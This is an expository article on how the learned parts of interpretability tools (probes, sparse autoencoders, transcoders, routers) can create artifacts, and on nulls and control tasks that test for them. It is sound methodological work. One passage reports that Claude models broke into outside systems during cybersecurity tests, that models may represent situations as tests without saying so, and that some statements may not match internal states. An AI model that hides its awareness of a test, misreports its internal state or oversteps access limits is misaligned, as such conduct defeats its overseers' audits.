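# When learned components of interpretability tools reflect the tool rather than the model

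## What is trained in an interpretability tool, and how that can shape the finding

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It is needed because developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. To find those mechanisms, researchers either break a network into parts and try to work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

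Both approaches now rely on tools that contain trained parts. A trained part depends on its data, objective and random initialization, so a pattern found with the tool may describe the *studied model*, which is the network that a claim is about, or it may be a *tool artifact*. A tool artifact is a pattern that comes from the tool's training, capacity or design.

### Activations, layers and loss

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the vector a layer computes for a token is called an *activation*. Inside a layer, an attention module carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position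 separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the activation after a given layer as the embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs up to that layer have added. Because the activation is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component contributed.

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every input. Training starts from random parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from a target, an optimiser works out how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats over many batches of data. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicted the next token. If two settings of the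 parameters reach the same loss, the loss favours neither, even if they work quite differently inside.

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which usually grows with more parameters or more nonlinear layers. Hyperparameters are settings that a person fixes before training, such as the network's size or the weight of a penalty.

To train each of these tools, researchers freeze the studied model, record its activations on a body of text, and adjust only the tool's parameters. What the tool learns therefore depends on its own loss, and most of the losses below have no term for whether the result matches how the studied model works.

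### The tools and what each one minimises

A *probe* is a small supervised model that predicts a property of the input from an activation. The researcher has to name the property in advance, which Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as inherent to the method. The researcher then labels examples and trains the probe to minimise its prediction error on them, while, as *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) specifies, the studied model's vectors stay frozen. A linear probe computes

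ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's parameters, and g turns raw scores into a prediction. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear hidden layers in the place of W. High accuracy shows that a probe of that kind can decode the property from the activation. It leaves open whether any later layer uses the property.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Its motivation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. An SAE takes in an activation h, and its encoder produces a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation, ĥ, by adding up the directions that belong to the nonzero entries. One such entry, with its activation rule and its output direction, is a *latent*, and all the latents together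 form the dictionary. The standard loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, weighted by the hyperparameter λ. Designers would rather penalise *L0*, the number of latents active on a token, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser can't use it. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE could lower the substitute penalty without switching off any latents, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by holding the directions to unit length, but the penalty still makes latent values smaller than they should be. The Top-K rule, which *RouterInterp* (2026) adopts, avoids this problem by having the encoder keep only the largest few entries and set the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Researchers usually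 report L0 alongside *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

A *transcoder* has the same sparse middle as an SAE, but it is trained to imitate a computation rather than to describe a vector. It takes the input to a component, usually an MLP, and predicts that component's output. Its loss is the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its loss sums the errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty with two hyperparameters. They substitute the trained transcoder for the MLPs to get what they call a replacement model, and they warn that it may use different mechanisms from the original. Different methods can give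 the same answer, as a memorised times table and long multiplication do for 7 × 8. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement computes its output in the same way as the part it replaces.

A *crosscoder* encodes activations from several layers or several models into one shared sparse vector, then reconstructs each layer's or model's activations with a separate decoder. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on each latent's value, weighted by the total length of its decoder directions. When a crosscoder is trained on two models, such as one model before and after further training, a latent whose direction is long in one decoder and close to zero in the other looks like something that only one model has. The penalty increases with the length of the direction in each decoder, which is one reason to treat such a latent with care.

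An *alignment map* is a trained transformation that matches a network's activations to something else, such as another network's activations or the variables of a human-written algorithm. In distributed alignment search, a well-known example, the researcher learns a change of basis and swaps the chosen directions between inputs. The loss measures how far the network's outputs after the swap are from the algorithm's predictions. The objective therefore does depend on the studied model's behaviour, but training can still select whichever directions make the algorithm fit best.

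*Language-model explainers* put activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an autoencoder made of two language models. One turns an activation into text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training minimises the difference between the original activation and the reconstructed one. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Readability comes chiefly from a first round of training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the result.

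Finally, a *router* takes in an activation and selects which of several parts will handle the token. It scores the parts, keeps the one or few with the highest scores, and usually weights their outputs by those scores. Routers rarely have their own training target. Designers train a router jointly with the parts to lower a shared loss, and often add a *load-balancing loss*, which penalizes uneven use of the parts.

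### Native routers and tool routers

A router can be part of the model being studied or part of the interpretability tool. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) study Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google whose layers have 128 such experts and use eight per token. The router that picks the eight is a *native router*, meaning that it belongs to the model being studied. If expert 76 runs on a token, that is a fact about the model, just as an activation is, and anyone can observe it without training anything. The reason the router chose that expert is less clear, because the choice may reflect load-balancing pressure during the model's training as much as the token's meaning.

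A *tool router* is one that a researcher adds and trains as part of the analysis. Switch SAEs and multi-expert SAEs use such a router to study an ordinary dense model, which has no experts. They divide the SAE's dictionary into several smaller ones, and the router learns to send each activation to one or a few of them. Suppose the third dictionary ends up receiving all the computer code. That dictionary is part of the tool, and the router learned the division because it lowered the tool's loss. Another seed or number of dictionaries might have produced a different division. The division may also follow a real boundary in the activations, since the router takes them as input, but until someone shows that it does, the router's choices are facts about the tool.

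Some designs combine learned components with native ones. Bistras and Johnson give every expert in a mixture-of-experts layer its own small dictionary and use the model's frozen router to select which dictionaries are active, so only the dictionaries come from the tool. *RouterInterp* instead treats a native router as the thing to be explained and uses an SAE to describe what it responds to, so the terms of the explanation are learned.

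### Four places a pattern can come from

People usually hope that what an interpretability tool finds comes from the studied model's training. A network predicts the next word better if it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, so training may well lead it to carry that information in its activations.

The input data can also produce a pattern. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe that seems to detect one may be detecting the other. If an SAE is trained on text without any computer code, training will not push it to devote latents to code, whatever the studied model can do with code.

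The architecture also constrains activations before any learning. In the Gemma model, each expert's last step maps 704 numbers to a vector of 2,816, so all of an expert's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the full width. Bistras and Johnson point out that a dictionary assigned to one expert benefits from this automatically. Similarly, the residual stream carries each word's embedding to higher layers, so a tool can often recover the word there even if the layers in between have random weights.

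The remaining influence on the finding is the tool itself, through its loss, capacity, seed and hyperparameters. Capacity affects how finely a dictionary divides things. A small SAE may have one latent for "bank" where a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks, and neither count is the number of bank concepts in the model. To see the effect of the loss, take a two-dimensional dictionary with four directions of unit length: right, up, up-right and down-right. The point three units right and one unit up can be written as 3 "right" + 1 "up", as 2√2 "up-right" + √2 "down-right", or as √2 "up-right" + 2 "right". All three rebuild the point exactly with two latents each, so they have the same explained variance and L0. Their penalties ‖z‖₁ are 4, about 4.24 and about 3.41, so the loss favors the third. If the network had built the point from "right" and "up", the SAE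 would reconstruct the point correctly but misidentify its components.

This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether the available evidence singles out one of the explanations the tool allows. For SAEs, the problem gets harder as the directions overlap more, and superposition predicts this overlap.

### A probe that has memorised its words

In practice, several sources shape a finding together. For example, a probe can be trained to predict the part of speech of 500 common English words from each word's embedding, before any layer has mixed in the context. The probe can do well without information about grammar, as long as the 500 vectors are distinguishable and it has enough parameters to attach a tag to each. A linear probe has enough. If the 500 vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors of 768 numbers practically always are, then for any assignment of tags, even a nonsensical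 one, some matrix W reproduces it.

Testing the probe on new sentences does not rule out memorization, because the new sentences contain the same words. The probe will tag "table" as a noun wherever it occurs and will go wrong only on words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Its accuracy will look impressive, but the studied model's training may have contributed nothing to it, because people supplied the tags, an untrained network would also have distinct vectors for the words, and the probe's own parameters store the mapping from vectors to tags.

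*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the general concern that a probe may "learn the task", and associates it particularly with larger probes. The studied model may also have placed its representations of nouns near one another, in which case a probe could succeed on words it wasn't trained on. Accuracy on words from the probe's training data is consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them requires a comparison, such as a control task, in which the same probe has to learn randomly assigned tags, or another *null*, a case built to lack the claimed property and analysed with the same tool.

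### What rests on the answer

Developers already use such tools to judge whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three among its alignment assessment methods: SAE features; activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations; and attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in the audit of the same model, partly to look for cases where it represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

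Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It examined the models' activations alongside their written reasoning and reruns from points in the transcripts. In September 2026, the company reported that the activation analyses for Claude Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements might be inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. A tool artifact in such evidence could make an honest model look deceptive, or supply a reassuring explanation for a model that should worry its auditors.

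## State the claim and choose what to compare it with

### Write a sentence about the studied model

"The probe reached 90% accuracy" is a statement about a probe. Before running any control, a researcher has to turn a result like this into a statement about the studied model, and usually more than one is available. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the possible claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions:

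- Association: refusal is decodable from this layer.
- Intervention: changing this layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. An accurate probe supports only the claim that the activations are associated with refusal, because another concept encoded in an earlier layer could affect both. A successful intervention doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect.

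Published claims often go further than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The figure partly reflects loose vocabulary, because they scored verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They blame unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list those assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

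### Ask what else could lower the loss

The next step is to list every part of the tool that is learned. These parts are the matrix W and the offset b for a linear probe, and the encoder and every dictionary direction for an SAE. The researcher's choices belong on the list too, because trying twelve layers and reporting the best one also fits the tool to the data.

The next step is to ask what else could lower the tool's loss if the claim were false. For example, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews could succeed because the network computes the reviewer's opinion, or because the probe has memorised which words are favourable. The second is a rival explanation, and a comparison has to address each rival explanation.

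Some rivals are very simple. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers compress a system into a few variables and test whether those variables predict their own future. A rule that maps every state to zero passes this test perfectly, since zero always follows zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. Testing on held-out data did not help reject it. The rule failed on all 129 systems when the compressed variables also had to preserve some measurable quantities chosen in advance.

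### The dead salmon and the random network

The best-known case of a standard analysis finding an effect where none existed comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan has about 130,000 small volumes (voxels), and the analysis tests each one separately. At the common threshold of p < 0.001, that many tests would give about 130 false positives on average. The analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. After correction for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

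Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most, correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Heap and colleagues (2026) report similar failures for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and alignment maps can also fit an algorithm to a random network.

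The analogy is imperfect. The salmon's scan contained only noise, so correcting for the number of tests removed the result. But the random BERT's activations carry information about the reviews, because the average of a sentence's word vectors depends on which words the sentence contains, even if the vectors are random. More data would improve the probe. The mistake is to credit the probe's accuracy to something BERT learned.

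Méloux and colleagues also describe the salmon's voxels as "predictive" of emotional situations, but Bennett and colleagues compared viewing photographs with rest and did not test for a difference between emotions. This small slip is an example of the mismatch between measure and claim that Méloux and colleagues warn about.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues trace most of these failures to a lack of identifiability. To define it exactly, they describe an interpretability task by three choices. The queries, with a distribution μ, are the questions an explanation has to answer, such as what the network outputs on an input, or what it would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero. The admissible explanations form a set E. The discrepancy D measures how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The expected error of an explanation e is then

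L(e) = 𝔼 [ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ.

For a linear probe, each query is a request for the label that goes with an activation, the set E of admissible explanations consists of linear maps, and the discrepancy is the classification loss. A task is identifiable if only one explanation in E reaches the lowest error, ignoring differences declared harmless in advance, such as the order of an SAE's latents.

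With these definitions, an explanation can fail in four ways. *Estimation error* comes from too few inputs or queries, and more data reduces it. *Misspecification* means that nothing in E answers the queries well, as when a tool allows only linear maps and the network encodes the property nonlinearly. The error then stays high however much data the researcher collects. *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, and more answers to the same queries will not break the tie. A *mismatch between measure and claim* means that the number is correct but measures something other than what is claimed, as when someone cites decoding accuracy as proof that the network uses a property.

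A tiny network can show non-identifiability. It copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1, so its output always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for the part responsible by setting the other nodes to zero. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the right answer, "both", and leaves A and B tied. No simplicity rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them. However, setting A to 1 when X = 0 makes the network output 1, while the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. When E contains a perfect explanation, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

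Trained networks have far more ties between explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly alone. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every intervention test. In a wider set of experiments, increasing the layer width from two to five neurons raised the median number of subnetwork readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Preferring sparser explanations did not single one out.

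These are toy networks, and training one on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model, which performs many tasks, may therefore be less ambiguous per neuron. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks. One larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

### Objections to treating explanations as statistics

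Méloux and colleagues respond to several other views. One is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. They reply that the fixes so far, such as random baselines and probes of limited capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. A realist may insist that the network implements one true algorithm, but would still need evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but simplicity cannot separate A from B in the example above. Some statisticians would treat explanations as descriptive statistics and leave causality out. That suits a claim about what is decodable, but not the claim that a component carries out a step, because that claim is about interventions.

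The pragmatic view, that an explanation is good if it is useful, is harder to answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that a usefulness benchmark without a null can also produce false positives ("dead salmons"). But if a company only wants a probe to flag harmful requests, and tests it on the requests it will handle in use, it may not matter whether the signal comes from the network's training or from the words themselves. The source matters once someone tries to explain why the probe works or uses the probe under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues note that probes built on SAE latents have failed when the data changed.

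The framework also lets a researcher choose queries and admissible explanations that favour a preferred answer, as long as they report the choice. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

### Choose the nulls

Comparing a trained network with a random one is an old idea. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) cites work from the same year in which untrained networks beat many trained ones on several probing tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on. It randomised the classifier's weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Some maps still looked plausible when the weights were random.

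A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Comparing with a null can therefore miss a difference because the test data cannot reveal it.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied formal tests to circuits, the small subnetworks thought to carry out a behaviour. Circuits hard-coded into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

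The table below lists the main nulls against the four possible sources of a pattern: the studied model's training, the input data, the architecture and the tool. If a pattern persists under a null, it does not depend on the source that the null removes.

| Null | How to build it | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Redraw all of the studied model's weights from their starting distribution | The model's training | Input data, architecture, tool |
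| Re-randomised blocks | Redraw the weights of some layers and keep the rest | Training in those layers | Training elsewhere, input data, architecture, tool |
| Random rotation | Multiply every activation by the same random rotation matrix | Any link, from training or architecture, to individual neurons or later layers | The information in the activations, whatever its source; the tool |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random among the examples and refit the tool | The link between input data and labels, and anything training added to it | Architecture; the tool's ability to fit noise |
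| Early checkpoint | Run the tool on a copy of the model saved early in training | Later training | Earlier training, input data, architecture, tool |
| Frozen tool parts | Keep part of the tool at its random starting values and train the rest | What that part of the tool learned | The model's training, input data, architecture, the rest of the tool |

Some nulls are useless for some claims. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. Rotation is more useful for testing a claim about single neurons, or about a learned map between two models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied a random rotation to such a map. The share of variance the map explained in the second model's activations fell to about −0.96, far worse than always guessing the average. CKA, a popular similarity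 score, did not change, because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map.

Shuffled labels and early checkpoints also detect different problems. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on Pythia language models to compare pairs of numbers. The probes scored below 0.56 with shuffled labels, but 0.86 to 0.89 with the true labels on the models' random starting weights. The test pairs reused individual numbers from the training pairs, so a probe could memorise a value for each number. Shuffling the labels cannot expose this shortcut because it makes the memorised values useless.

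A null comparison also has to go through the whole analysis. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a learned direction in a model's activations affects the model's answers. It refits the direction on shuffled labels, with the same items, layer, normalisation and intervention, to show what the fitting procedure produces without real labels. It also tries random directions that match the typical spread of the activations, to show whether almost any typical direction would affect the answers.

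Most of these nulls are quick to run for a probe, but comparing an SAE against twenty random networks requires training twenty more dictionaries.

### Beating chance and beating a random network

A probe beats chance if the activations contain any usable information about the label. They usually do, even in an untrained network, because they are computed from the input. Beating a probe trained on the same architecture with random weights is harder, because that network's activations also retain much of the input.

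Méloux and colleagues measured the difference in three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. The sentiment experiment used BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its later layers had a larger advantage over the random networks, and averaging over tokens favours any method that just registers which words are present.

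The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers outperformed the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they outperformed a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word embeddings.

In the third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, ending about 25 standard deviations above them, so the later layers did add something. But because this null keeps the trained embeddings, it cannot show how much of the 45% the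 model learned.

Other work finds the same gap between chance and a random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual activation dimensions, on a scale where chance is 0.50. Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and a version with random weights scored 0.68, so random weights account for about half of the score above chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) perturbed one sentence in a list and trained a probe to identify it, among nine choices, from a later token. In untrained networks the probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens, compared with about 11% without a perturbation. An untrained network can therefore carry a detectable signal through at least 256 tokens of text.

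### Turn the comparison into a p-value

With several null networks, a researcher can calculate how surprising the studied model's score would be if it were just another null. This is a Monte Carlo test. Choose a score T, such as probe accuracy, run the whole analysis on the studied model and on B nulls, and compute

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the studied model) / (B + 1).

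If the studied model is no different from the nulls, its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of the twenty random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 3/21, or about 0.14.

Leaving out the added 1 makes the test too lenient. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that with 20 nulls and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected fraction gives a false positive 2 times in 21, almost twice the intended rate. It can also produce a p-value of zero, which no later correction can undo. In their example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each would produce about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had any effect. Testing every latent in a large SAE creates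 the same problem.

Testing many layers raises the same problem as the salmon study, because some layers may pass by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for BERT's twelve layers it becomes 0.05/12, or 1/240. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random networks, so no layer could pass with only 100. Taking the best layer's score in every network, trained or random, and running a single test on those scores requires fewer random networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity. Models trained on stories beat random ones with p-values as low as 0.016, but after correction for twelve tests the lowest was 0.145.

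A test at 0.05 with fully random weights as the null still lets through up to one in twenty dead salmon artifacts, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that none can remain. A low p-value also doesn't show how large the difference is. The geography probe's lead of 25 standard deviations and a narrow win over all 100 nulls would both give p = 1/101, so researchers also have to report the size of the lead.

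### Nulls that are too easy to beat

How demanding a test is depends on its nulls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested models of gene data against increasingly strict nulls, and many patterns that passed the weak nulls disappeared under the stronger ones. Its strictest rule requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) similarly requires a pretrained model to beat both its random version and shuffled labels, because either comparison alone leaves another explanation possible.

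Rejecting every null may not be enough to establish a claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined a common way of labelling SAE latents, which gives each latent the meaning of the token it is most strongly associated with. The method rejected all 16 nulls, including random directions and scrambled latents. Removing a strongly associated latent from the model's computation harmed predictions of the matching token more than other predictions for 45% of the latents that could be tested, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The association was therefore informative, but for more than half of those tested, the intervention did not support the stronger claim that the latent contributes specifically to predicting that token.

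## Test a probe with labels it can only memorise

Shuffling labels doesn't detect a probe that has memorised a label for each word, because it breaks the link between words and labels as well as the link between grammar and labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) removes only the link to grammar, by giving each word a random label and using that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and storing its label, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise.

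### One random label for each word

Linguists distinguish word types, the entries in a vocabulary, from tokens, their occurrences in a text. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each token. To build the matching control task, a researcher

1. draws a random tag for each word type, independently of every other type and with the tag frequencies of the real data;
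2. relabels every token in the training and test text with its type's tag, whatever the context;
3. trains a second probe of the same design on the same activations and the new labels.

If "run" is randomly assigned the tag "adjective", it keeps that tag in both "run home" and "a long run". Both probes choose among the same 45 tags, and common tags stay common, so guessing works about equally well in the two tasks.

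In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on, as "the" depends on "cat". The random label can't be a fixed position, because sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

The result of the comparison is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

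with both accuracies measured on held-out text.

No probe can memorise a word that was missing from its training text, so the control accuracy has a ceiling. If s is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the remaining tokens, then

ceiling = s + (1 − s)c.

Suppose s is 96% and guessing the most common tag is right 15% of the time. The ceiling on control accuracy is then 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.966, or 96.6%. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real tags and 92% on the control tags has a selectivity of 5 points, and it has memorised the tags for about 95% of the test tokens whose tags it could have memorised. If it had memorised all of them, with the same accuracy on the real tags, its selectivity would still be 0.4 points.

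If the test set contains only new types, s is zero and the ceiling collapses. This happened in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which used Pythia language models. Some of its probes predicted how frequent a word or word sequence is, and were tested only on sequences left out of the training set. They were scored by R², the share of variation explained, which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average. The control probes all had a negative R², so selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score, and for some tasks higher than 1. These selectivity values give no information about memorising, because the split made memorising useless.

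### How much the ELMo probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model that passes a vector for each word through two recurrent layers. They trained probes on the first layer with 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus that linguists annotated by hand. The multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix. The results, in per cent, were as follows (discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding).

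| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edge | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edge | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

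On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points, to 97.3%, and control accuracy by 21.6 points, to 92.8%. Reporting only the 97.3% would hide the fact that this probe can attach nearly any tag to nearly any word. The linear probe memorises much less, though 71.2% on meaningless tags is still a lot.

The results for dependency edges are less clear. Adding a hidden layer raises accuracy on the real task by 3.3 points, which may reflect real syntax that a bilinear probe cannot extract, but the probe with the hidden layer scores slightly higher on the random rules than on the grammar. Hewitt and Liang's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, which would make it look far safer than the other probes, but their table gives that figure for a bilinear probe trained with dropout and 6.6 for the default probe.

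Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes with those of ten probes that had one hidden layer. The hidden layer helped most with telling adjectives from nouns. But probes with the hidden layer often tagged a singular proper noun as plural when the word ended in -s, as in "Environmental Systems Co.", and linear probes made this mistake much less often. Their hypothesis, based on manual inspection, is that the larger probe detects a plural-looking ending and a proper name separately and combines them into its own distinction. If this is right, the extra layer distorts the probe's results as well as inflating them.

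### Which limits on the probe help

The usual ways of restraining a probe aim to narrow the gap between its training and test accuracy, but memorising words creates no such gap. That may be why dropout, the most popular method, did so little. Dropout switches off random units during training. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the part-of-speech probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer, and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. It helped the linear and bilinear probes, which needed it less. Stopping the training early made little difference on parts of speech, though it improved the multilayer probes on dependency edges.

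Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer part-of-speech probe still scored 97.2 on the real task, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6, which raised selectivity to 16.6. Ten units are evidently enough to separate the parts of speech, but they limit the probe's capacity to memorise thousands of arbitrary word-label pairs.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list does. On dependency edges, it lowered the probes' accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, suited that task better. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering its accuracy by 1.8 points. None of these methods worked over a broad range of settings, so Hewitt and Liang had to search for good values.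 Even after the search, the linear and bilinear probes were the most selective.

### When accuracy and selectivity rank layers differently

Several earlier studies found that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes are also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second), but their selectivity is higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

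The reversal comes from the control task, where accuracy drops from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word from it more easily, and the word is usually enough to predict the tag. The first layer's 0.6-point lead may therefore come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar.

A test on a network with random weights strengthens the argument. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's input vectors through an untrained recurrent network and probed the output. The linear probe scored 96.3%, close to its score on ELMo's second layer, and the probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1%, slightly above its 97.0% on the second layer. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. But the linear probe's selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6. Probes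 on the second layer reach similar accuracy with less access to word identity, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that these probes must be using something ELMo learned.

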